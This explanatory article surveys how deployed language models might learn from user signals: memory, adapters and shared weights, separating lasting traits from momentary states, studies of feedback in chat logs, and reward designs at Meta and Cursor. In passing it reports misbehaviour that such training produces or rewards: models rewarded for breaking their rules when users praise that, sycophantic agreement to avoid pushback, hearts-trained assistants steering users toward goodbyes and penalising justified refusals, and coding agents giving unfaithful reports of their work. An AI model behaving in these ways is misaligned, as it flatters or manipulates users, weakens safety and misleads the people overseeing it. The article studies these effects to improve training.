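# Which user signals a deployed AI model should learn from, and how to tell lasting traits from temporary states

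## How a deployed model can learn from its users

A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training adjusts those numbers, and developers normally finish it before release. They first train the model to predict text from books and the web, then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, points out that telling the released model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. If an assistant seems to remember a user from last week, that is because the software around it keeps notes in a separate database and looks them up.

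As people use a deployed model, they leave a record of how well it is doing. They rate responses with a thumbs up or down, keep or delete suggestions, rephrase questions, or give up. Some developers now train models on this record after release, which is one form of continual learning. The record is difficult to learn from because users were trying to get something done, and most weren't thinking about teaching the model.

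There are decent reasons not to update a deployed model's weights. New training tends to overwrite old abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's explainer, if a model updated on every message, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating models after release, ranks "loss of certification" as the main drawback, above computing time. Benchmark reports, integration tests, outside sign-offs and red-team reviews (organised attempts to make the model misbehave) all refer to one particular set of weights, so they no longer describe the model once those weights change. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, makes the same point from the customer's side: "If it worked yesterday, it should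 work today."

### Four places to keep what a user teaches

Changing the weights for everyone is only one way to keep something learned from a user, and the most drastic. There are three others.

The simplest way for a deployed model to learn from a user is through the current conversation. What the user has written so far is in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once, and shapes the next answer without any training. It affects no other users and is lost when the conversation ends. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) in its window, or some 25 novels according to Transformer's explainer. But even a large window is finite, and Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* that each experience included leaves less room for others and that processing them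 takes extra computation.

A stored memory or profile is text that the software saves outside the model and puts back into later conversations. It lasts until somebody deletes it, and it usually affects one user or one organisation. It can hold more than personal details. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) used such a memory to store verdicts on its past work, along with later corrections. Without any change to its weights, it succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a baseline that consulted a fixed store of documents. The saved experience also helped when the researchers gave it to a different model. The weakness is that saved text has no effect unless it goes back through the context window. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) observes that commercial assistants overwhelmingly rely on this kind of memory, and that the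 summaries degrade as the software repeatedly compresses them.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Transformer's explainer compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook and says that one adapter takes about as much storage as a short phone video. A per-user adapter lasts until someone retrains or discards it, and it affects only the person it is loaded for. It can hold habits that are hard to put into words. But it needs enough examples from that person to train on, and it generally works only with the base model it was trained with, whereas notes in plain language can move to the next model. Giving each person a full private copy of the weights would require far more computation, because hardware runs efficiently only when many conversations share the same weights. The Dwarkesh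 Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that serving an individual this way could take a hundred or more times as much computation.

Finally, a model can learn through changes to its shared weights. Such a change, called a shared update, affects every user in every conversation until a later update undoes it. Any narrower change is an individual update. The difference matters most when the model has learned something wrong, because a user can delete a bad line from a profile, but there is no comparable way to remove one person's contribution from weights that also learned from a million others.

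Starting with the most reversible of the four places seems right as a default, but what a model learns there may not last. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends roughly this default. It suggests putting new information into memory first, watching how the system uses it, and moving only what proves stable into the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) took one small model through three unrelated subjects in turn, tool use, finance and biology. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions gained almost 40% on the finance stage and lost nearly all of it after the biology stage. The one method that ended at or above its starting score in all three subjects changed the weights while keeping the model close to its own earlier outputs. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error form of training,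 was the best at absorbing changed facts but was sensitive to noise in the reward, and signals from users contain a lot of noise.

### What users reveal, and at what cost

From here on, a signal means anything a user does or says that carries information about how good the model's output was. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, while implicit feedback is a judgment inferred from the user's behaviour. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that adapt to individuals, describes explicit signals as often highly informative but sparse, which is why developers turn to implicit ones.

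| Signal | Cost to the user | How common | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or emoji reaction | A click, and a moment away from the task | Rare: most answers get none | The answer was good; the user liked its tone; the user agreed with it |
| Accepted or kept edit | Nothing beyond the work itself | Constant in code editors and writing tools, absent from most chats | The edit was right; it was close enough to repair; the user did not read it |
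| Follow-up message | A line of typing, which the user needed to write anyway | Present whenever a conversation goes past one exchange | A correction, a refinement, thanks, or a change of subject |
| Returning the next day | Nothing | Observable for anyone with an account | The product is useful; habit; the employer pays for no other |

The second column explains much of the third. It also helps explain which users give each signal. Rating an answer takes a little effort and brings the user no direct benefit, so the people who do it may be the delighted and the annoyed, and a developer who trains on ratings alone would learn only from them. Kept edits avoid this bias because everyone who uses the tool produces them. When a user returns the next day, though, the developer can't tell which of perhaps forty answers brought them back.

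Of the signals users give, follow-up messages are the most informative because users can say in them what was wrong. They are also the hardest to interpret, and those in conversation logs contain a lot of noise. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a user who leaves after one answer may have got exactly what they wanted or may have given up.

### From a signal to a change in the weights

In conventional training, the judgments come from paid annotators, whose choices become the "human preferences" that guide the model (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*). Developers now use the same methods to train models on signals from users.

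People cannot score every answer a model produces in training, so developers build a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good an answer is. They typically show annotators two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer over the other. Equal scores predict an even split, and a much higher score for one answer predicts that nearly everyone will prefer it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the main model from drifting too far from its original behavior.

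Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the point of comparison. But deployed assistants rarely show users two answers side by side. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) instead trains on single answers, each labeled yes or no. KTO can therefore use a thumbs-down directly, while DPO also needs a better answer, which someone has to find or write.

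Which model wrote the answers also matters. On-policy data come from the version being trained, so they contain the mistakes that version actually makes. Logs from an earlier version may record complaints about faults that the current one no longer has. A deployed model produces new data all day, and these are on-policy if the developer trains on them before releasing its successor.

### "Make it shorter"

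Suppose a user asks an assistant how to contest a parking fine, gets a 600-word answer, and replies, "Make it shorter."

A user may ask for a shorter version of a 600-word answer for several reasons, and what the model should learn depends on the reason. If the answer was padded and anyone would have found it so, the fault is in the model and should be fixed with a shared update. If this user prefers brief answers across subjects and over time, the preference belongs only in their profile or adapter. If they are reading on a phone at a bus stop and would have wanted all 600 words at a desk, the system should keep nothing after the conversation ends. Sometimes the request supports no conclusion, because the user was testing the assistant or fitting the text into a form with a character limit, and neither reason bears on whether the answer was good.

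Under all these readings, the system should give a shorter answer now. They differ only in what it should keep afterwards, which it can't determine from the three words alone.

Psychologists use "trait" for the part of a person's preferences or behaviour that stays the same across occasions, and "state" for the part that comes from the mood, time pressure or task of one occasion. Measurement error is variation that comes only from imprecise observation, as when someone gives the same answer four stars and then, a minute later and in the same mood, three. Statistical models treat an observation as the sum of these parts. For example, if a user's preferred answer length averages 200 words over a year but they want 60 at the bus stop, the average is the trait and the 140-word difference is the state. One message isn't enough to separate the two, and neither are five messages from the same bus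 stop, because they all share one occasion. Separating them takes observations from different days and different tasks.

Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish a user's history, which captures relatively stable characteristics, from the live interaction, which reflects momentary intent. They also separate preferences about manner, such as tone and reasoning style, from preferences about subject matter, and describe preferences about manner as often stable across tasks. A request for brevity concerns manner, so under this scheme it looks like a trait. But as the bus stop example shows, even a usually stable kind of preference can come entirely from the circumstances on a given morning.

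### The argument over learning from deployment

In 2026, experts disagreed about whether a deployed model's weights need to learn from users at all. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February that they may not. He said that training before release gives a model broad skills, and that the context window provides a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job. A context of a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. Together, he said, the two "may just be enough" for systems that match a country full of geniuses. In programming, for example, a model can read the whole codebase into its context and immediately acquire what a new employee might need six months to learn. Anthropic was still working on continual learning, and Amodei saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen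 Institute for AI quoted in Transformer's explainer, was blunter and expected further scaling to deliver something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued the other side in June, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes into serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model, although only deployment shows what people want from it and where it fails. He argues that context cannot grow forever to hold all that, and that saved notes are no substitute. He compares them to notes passed along a line of saxophone students, each of whom plays once and then writes advice for the next. However good the notes are, no student plays well on the first try. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a more general version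 of this view. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises his argument that a model must keep updating because the world is so much more complex than any model of it. Patel still held his view in November despite rapid progress elsewhere. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but still cannot work as his video editor.

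Mirtaheri and colleagues directly compared learning from context alone with learning from context plus weight updates. They gave a nine-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one software library or querying one database, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without any learning, 49.4% when its earlier attempts were replayed in context, and 51.6% when weight updates through an adapter were added. Most of the improvement came from context, but with context alone the model often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, and the weight updates helped restore that habit. Automatic graders supplied all the feedback, and no sequence of tasks was longer than 44, so the experiment provides little evidence about months of work for a person with their own tastes.

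Much of the dispute concerns whether a model can learn the skills for a whole job. A preference for short answers is simpler and fits on one line of a profile. The case for updating weights is stronger where many users run into the same fault, since otherwise each of them has to correct it separately. Patel concedes that weight updates need more data than a single user can supply, and that the systems that do learn online learn one thing from all their users. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day which suggestions people accept. Present methods therefore favour pooling, which mixes requests prompted by a padded answer with those prompted by personal taste or by a temporary situation, such as waiting at a bus stop. Before a "make it shorter" goes into that pool, somebody has to decide whether it should change the model, and for whom.

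## Conversation logs: what users' replies say about an answer

Researchers have to find replies such as "make it shorter" among millions of ordinary messages before they can decide what those replies should change. They work mostly with a few public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models and comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. ShareLM combines several such open collections. The origin of a log affects what it contains. Liu, Zhang and Choi point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) that people use Chatbot Arena to test models, so their conversations are shorter and include more odd or ill-defined requests. WildChat is closer to everyday use.

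### Five kinds of reply

Much of this work sorts replies with a scheme from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend adapted the scheme from 2023 work by Dominic Petrak and colleagues on how people respond to a chatbot's errors. To see how common each kind of reply was, one of them read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one exchange. Excluding offensive and non-English conversations reduced the sample to 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback.

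| Kind of reply | Example | Cases out of 101 | What a developer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | The answer missed the request, and the next attempt may show what would have met it |
| Correcting, with the fix | "No, I wanted..." | 18 | What was wrong and what should replace it |
| Correcting, without the fix | "That's incorrect" | 13 | Only that the answer failed |
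| Asking for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 | The answer was on the right track but left something out or in doubt |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 | The user was satisfied, or polite |

When a user rephrases a request and the model's second answer is better than its first, the two answers form a preference pair for DPO.

The scheme has no category for users who notice a mistake and carry on, because nothing in the text shows that they noticed. There may be many of them. For comparison, Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019 and found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback.

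### Finding feedback in millions of messages

Estimates of how often users give feedback run from about one message in twelve to more than half. At the low end, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers who used a chat assistant in Google's own code editor for nine weeks. A language model rated every message that followed an answer, classifying about 7% as negative and 1% as positive. The developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on only 0.6% of answers, so their messages provided more than 13 times as much signal. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. In a sample they read by hand, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. At the high end, Liu and colleagues labelled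 every user message in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later messages.

Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count as feedback. Liu and colleagues include "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" because the first plot was incomplete. A sentiment classifier would miss this request because its tone is neutral. Their share is also higher because their LMSYS conversations were ones in which the 2024 study had already found feedback.

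All these logs contain far more complaints than praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 15 negative examples for every positive one. They suggest this is because users can get a better answer by correcting a model but gain nothing by thanking it.

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so researchers use language models to label them, and the early results were poor. In the 2024 study, an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, reported 134 pieces of feedback in conversations that the researchers had already labelled, of which 58 were correct. Its precision (the share of reported cases that are real) was 0.43, and its recall (the share of real cases that it finds) was 0.58. Some of the false alarms were debatable. One user got a generic description of how the model worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labelled this a complaint about missing information,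 while the human reader labelled it a new question. Detection got much worse when the researchers dropped the five categories and asked only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was. The model returned 693 passages, and none matched the human labels.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then ran this detector over all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and collected about 174,000 examples. At a precision of 0.43, more than half of those would be false alarms, but training on the positive examples still improved small models.

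Liu and colleagues got better results from GPT-4o-mini by putting worked examples in its instructions. It distinguished feedback from other messages with 81% accuracy on short excerpts, but 42% on whole conversations, which are what developers have. In a separate test, it labeled every reply in those conversations positive, negative or neutral, and only 30% of the replies it labeled negative were negative. People are more consistent, but they also disagree. Two of the researchers, making the same three-way choice, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 means two raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

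Newer detectors seem better. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, and judged its positive and negative labels mostly right when they checked 200 messages by hand. Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. In Nam and colleagues' logs, the classifier often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they had a second model separate out what the developer had typed. After this change, the labels matched human ones in 75% of the cases they checked, and in 85% of the negative ones. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were also slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15.

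### Why users complain, and what they praise

Even a perfectly detected complaint counts against an answer only if the answer was at fault. Liu and colleagues examined two other possible causes, refusals and badly written requests. Refusals made up around 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among random ones. Badly written requests explained a little more. On a scale that scores requests higher for qualities such as specificity and complexity, LMSYS requests that led to complaints averaged 0.23, against 0.31 for random ones. WildChat showed no such gap. The researchers conclude that most complaints come from unsatisfactory answers.

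The findings about praise are more worrying. The LMSYS requests that led to praise had the lowest quality, at 0.18, and in both collections the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Reading the requests showed that this was because many of these users were trying to get the model to break its own rules and praised it when it did. A developer who rewarded all praise would therefore also reward the model for breaking its rules.

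A small number of complaints about refusals can largely determine where a reward model draws the line between helping and refusing. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, so they removed about 572 such complaints from the negative labels in a dataset of 186,000, or about 0.3% of the labels. They then trained one reward model on the cleaned data and another on the uncleaned data. On test questions where refusing was right, the first preferred the refusal 90% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the second. But on harmless questions, the first preferred a helpful answer less often, 72% of the time compared with 97%.

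Users also object to being contradicted. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis in which a language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct. When the assistant was judged right, users pushed back on 19.3% of its disagreements with them and 7.2% of its agreements. When it was judged wrong, the figures were 23.8% and 12.2%. Users therefore objected more often to correct disagreement than to mistaken agreement, so a model that learned to avoid pushback would learn to agree. Correctness may matter more than this, though. When a different model labeled 150 disagreements, users had pushed back on 27% of those it judged wrong and 14% of those it judged right.

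Nam and colleagues warn that satisfaction is also an unreliable sign of correctness in programming, where a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with one that contains a subtle bug. But programmers also send some of the most checkable complaints. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined messages from users who had challenged an agent's account of its own work. About 40% expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in a comparison sample, and some included test results. One user reported that a fix was "still failing in CI", meaning the automated tests that run on each change to the code. A developer can rerun those tests to check the complaint, which isn't possible with a complaint like "I don't like this".

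### Rewriting an answer with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a complaint is useful beyond the fact that the user complained. They took 1,000 answers with negative feedback from each collection. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, wrote two replacements for each answer, one from the user's request alone and one from the request, the rejected answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two replacements.

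Giving the model the user's complaint didn't improve the replacement answer. On LMSYS, replacements written with the complaint beat those written without it in 48% of comparisons when the reward model was also given the complaint, and in 19% when it was given only the original request. On WildChat the figures were 44% and 9%. When the reward model was given the complaint, both kinds of replacement beat the original answer at least 81% of the time, so a new attempt by a better model seemed to help as much as the user's feedback. The 19% and 9% are weaker evidence against using complaints, because a reward model that wasn't given "make it shorter" has no basis for favouring the shorter answer.

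The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, whose requests come from real users and are about five times as long. Training on replacements written with the complaint produced better scores than training on fresh attempts at the same requests in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, but worse scores in all four on WildBench. With WildChat data, for example, Vicuna scored 6.9 on MT-Bench after training on replacements written with the complaint and 6.4 after training on fresh attempts. On WildBench, it scored 23.4 and 28.0 respectively, compared with 26.0 before any of this training.

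Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Targeted corrections may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. Alternatively, WildBench requests spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. The second explanation fits better, since corrections that merely failed to help would not have pushed Vicuna below its starting score. It also fits the training method, in which each model learned to produce the corrected answer from the original request without seeing the complaint. Whenever a complaint reflected one person's taste, the model learned to add something the next user hadn't asked for.

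### Answers broken on purpose

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that users' words are useful but that automatic evaluation hides their usefulness. To be certain what was wrong with each answer, they had errors added to good ones. They took 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four broken versions of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a wrong one, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts loses the condition that limits it to inactive ones, so it would delete every account. Gemini also wrote short, lazy complaints like those a real user might type. Annotators checked 64 of the broken answers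 and found 92% clearly wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve all 2,000 broken answers, once with the complaint and once without it. Both also revised 1,000 real answers from ShareLM that users had complained about. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had resolved the issue.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged revisions in the usual way, picking the better of two without seeing the complaint. On the real answers, it picked the large model's revision made without the complaint over the one made with it, by 55% to 33%. That choice could be right where both revisions had fixed the problem, because the one made without the complaint might be better in other ways. So the researchers narrowed the comparison to cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. The last column of the table shows how often the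 judge picked that revision.

| Improver | Answers | Resolved without the complaint | Resolved with it | Judge picked the only revision that resolved the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Broken on purpose | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Large | Real | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small | Broken on purpose | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Small | Real | 26% | 53% | 54% |

For the small model on broken answers, the paper's main text gives resolution rates of 42.7% and 77.9%. These are lower than the rates in its tables, but the gain is similar. Vaguer complaints helped too. Just telling the model that its answer was wrong raised the resolution rate on broken answers by about 3 percentage points for the large improver and 10 for the small one.

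When the judge compared an original answer with a version that differed only by a planted error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It missed more errors once a model had rewritten both answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this partly to style, because revisions made without a complaint more often polish tone and formatting, which the judge seems to reward. They also found that a model judges less accurately on errors it has trouble fixing. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72% of the time for errors it needed the complaint to fix.

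The evidence is strong for the broken answers, where human annotators largely agreed with the automatic check on whether a revision had resolved the issue (a kappa of 0.81). For the real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, on 63 answers. The rise from 70% to 89% and the judge's 34% both depend on that check, so neither number is very reliable. The check also favours revisions by a model that has read the complaint, because it measures whether the revision did what the complaint asked. Real users are sometimes wrong, and in those cases following the complaint makes the answer worse and a judge is right to prefer the other revision.

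Automatic judges can do better if they know clearly what the user wanted. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned follow-up messages from WildChat into explicit criteria and had GPT-4o score answers against them. GPT-4o's scores agreed fairly well with people's (kappa of 0.63 on 283 criteria). The study kept only clear and actionable criteria, which may be why agreement was so much higher than for raw complaints.

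Li and colleagues also found evidence that users supply information that models lack. They asked six models, all now old, to predict from a user's request alone what the user would later reveal they wanted. Users revealed about three wishes each, and even with ten guesses the best model anticipated only around 40% of them. No model could have guessed all the rest, because people often work out what they want by looking at a first attempt.

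The 2025 and 2026 papers leave little doubt that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to, at least when the error is real, but they don't establish whether training on complaints improves later answers to other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model. Liu and colleagues did, but they used GPT-4 to score both benchmarks. If GPT-4 has the bias described in the 2026 paper, that could explain some of the loss on WildBench. The bias would have to be stronger on harder tasks, because GPT-4 also recorded a gain on MT-Bench. This is possible, since judges do worse on errors they can't fix themselves. Human readers could check by comparing the trained models' answers, but when Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small comparison of this kind, their annotators found it very hard because the answers were long, the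 differences were small and the subjects required expert knowledge.

### Would every user want the same change?

The 2026 study also differed from the 2025 one in which data it discarded. In a sample of real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found some that applied only to the person who made them. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. In the five-way scheme this is a correction with the fix, the most informative kind of complaint, because it tells the assistant what to write next. But a model trained on it would learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

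They therefore had Gemini 3 Flash read each complaint along with the conversation and decide whether it should apply to all future users asking the same question. This filter kept complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing crucial information, and removed those that came from taste or personal circumstances. It kept 47.9% of all the complaints. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions and marked 86.1% as correct and 7.3% as incorrect. The annotator didn't know enough to judge the rest.

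Whether a 7% error rate is acceptable depends on how the errors are distributed. The complaints about refusals that Peng and colleagues corrected were a far smaller share of their data, but they did so much damage because they all pushed the model in the same direction.

Liu and colleagues had no such filter, so their training data presumably included many requests like the vegan one. Neither group compared the same model trained on filtered and unfiltered complaints, a comparison that would show how much of the loss on WildBench came from other people's personal preferences.

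The filter's instructions use "Make it shorter" as an example of a complaint to discard. Discarding it is right if the user just happened to be reading on a phone, but wrong if the answer was padded. The filter can't reliably tell these cases apart because it processes one conversation at a time, and the best evidence of padding is that many different people ask for the same cut. Collecting feedback from more people does seem to help. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size and got better results when the feedback came from ten times as many users, perhaps because individual tastes cancel out.

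The complaints that fail the filter include much of what an assistant should remember about a particular person. But the filter only determines whether a complaint applies to other people, not how long it will hold for the person who made it. The pasta user would have sent the same message whether they had been vegan for ten years or had a vegan guest coming on Friday.

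## Deployed products: reactions, accepted edits and ratings as rewards

The companies that run assistants have far larger logs than the public collections, and they can also see which buttons users press and which edits users keep. Most train on ordinary consumer conversations by default. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Grok do so unless the user changes a setting, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, and the change protects only future conversations. Meta lets people in the EU and the UK object through a form but gives Americans no way to opt out.

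OpenAI may train on an entire ChatGPT conversation if the user rates an answer in it, even if they have opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If someone submits feedback with Gemini's Keep Activity setting turned off, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Trained reviewers read the feedback. When Google's reviewers check ordinary chats, they also judge whether the answers were poor and suggest better ones, so users' reactions pass through human judgment before they affect the model's weights.

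According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also train on the Claude conversations that users rate, and it stores them for up to five years. It first separates each rating from the user's identity, and it doesn't combine ratings with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it prevents Anthropic from comparing one person's ratings across several days to tell a trait from a state, so the ratings can support only updates shared by all users.

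Business customers are mostly absent from these data. OpenAI excludes them by default, as does GitHub for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on individual users' data, including their ratings and the outputs they accept or modify, unless they opted out. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and it reports, without giving figures, that acceptance rates then rose in several programming languages. Cursor, which makes a code editor, may train on prompts and editor actions when a user's Privacy Mode is off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

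Such terms allow a company to train but don't specify how. Only a few companies have described in any detail how they turn reactions or edits into rewards.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

The fullest account comes from Meta, whose chat assistant lets users press and hold a message to add a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these reactions to train a version of Meta's Llama model. They looked for a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and was clearly positive or negative.

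To check the link with long-term satisfaction, they examined whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how much each person used the assistant on that first day. When the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds.

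This is weaker support than it seems. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a difference of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average, and the comparison is largely between people who left a heart on their first day and people who didn't. Someone who already likes the product may well leave hearts and come back, whatever the quality of any particular answer. The correlation therefore describes a difference between users, but a reward must be based on which of several answers to the same user is better.

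Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict the probability that a message would receive a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Messages without a heart counted as negative, including those that users had found useful. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant also had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

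In a side experiment on a public dataset, a reward model trained on single answers marked good or bad was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs of answers at picking the preferred answer in a pair.

For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight of the heart score. All three also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3. At each step the model wrote four answers to a request, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

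| Weight of the heart score | Hearts in the live test, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Per million messages, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts and the other two versions about 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The evidence for the larger gain is much stronger.

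The trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, with almost no change in length. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation. Users often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the lower-weight version and judged it a healthy balance. But most of the rise in "bye" had already occurred at the lower weight, and in one of their examples that version answers a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

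The heart model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, which rarely receive hearts. Peng and colleagues had largely fixed a similar bias by correcting a few hundred complaints about refusals. Meta's attempt to filter its data barely helped, possibly because a refusal without a heart looks the same as the 99.9% of other messages without one. Meta relied on the separate safety reward instead, but safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, so that a farewell gets no reward from it unless the user really is leaving.

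### Who leaves feedback

Han and colleagues found that users gave hearts disproportionately often in conversations involving recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonding with the assistant. After training, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

A small group of users can dominate a rare signal. Suppose that a tenth of all messages belong to chats people have for company, and that users react with a heart to six in every thousand of those messages. If the overall rate is one in a thousand, those chats supply 60% of the hearts. An update to the model everyone shares would then spread the tone those users like to everybody, including people who want help with a parking fine.

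A developer can partly correct for this by giving less weight to hearts from the kinds of conversation where they are common. This doesn't correct for differences between people who react and people who never do, even when both ask for the same thing. Collecting more data doesn't help either, since ten times as many hearts from the same sort of user would have the same bias.

### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

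Programmers who use Cursor Tab respond to nearly every suggestion, because they either press Tab to accept it or keep typing. Bad suggestions interrupt them, so the model needs to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the probability that the user will accept, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

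0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. Showing nothing always has a reward of 0, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A developer can set any other threshold *t* by giving a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. If rejections had no penalty, the model would do best by always suggesting something. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

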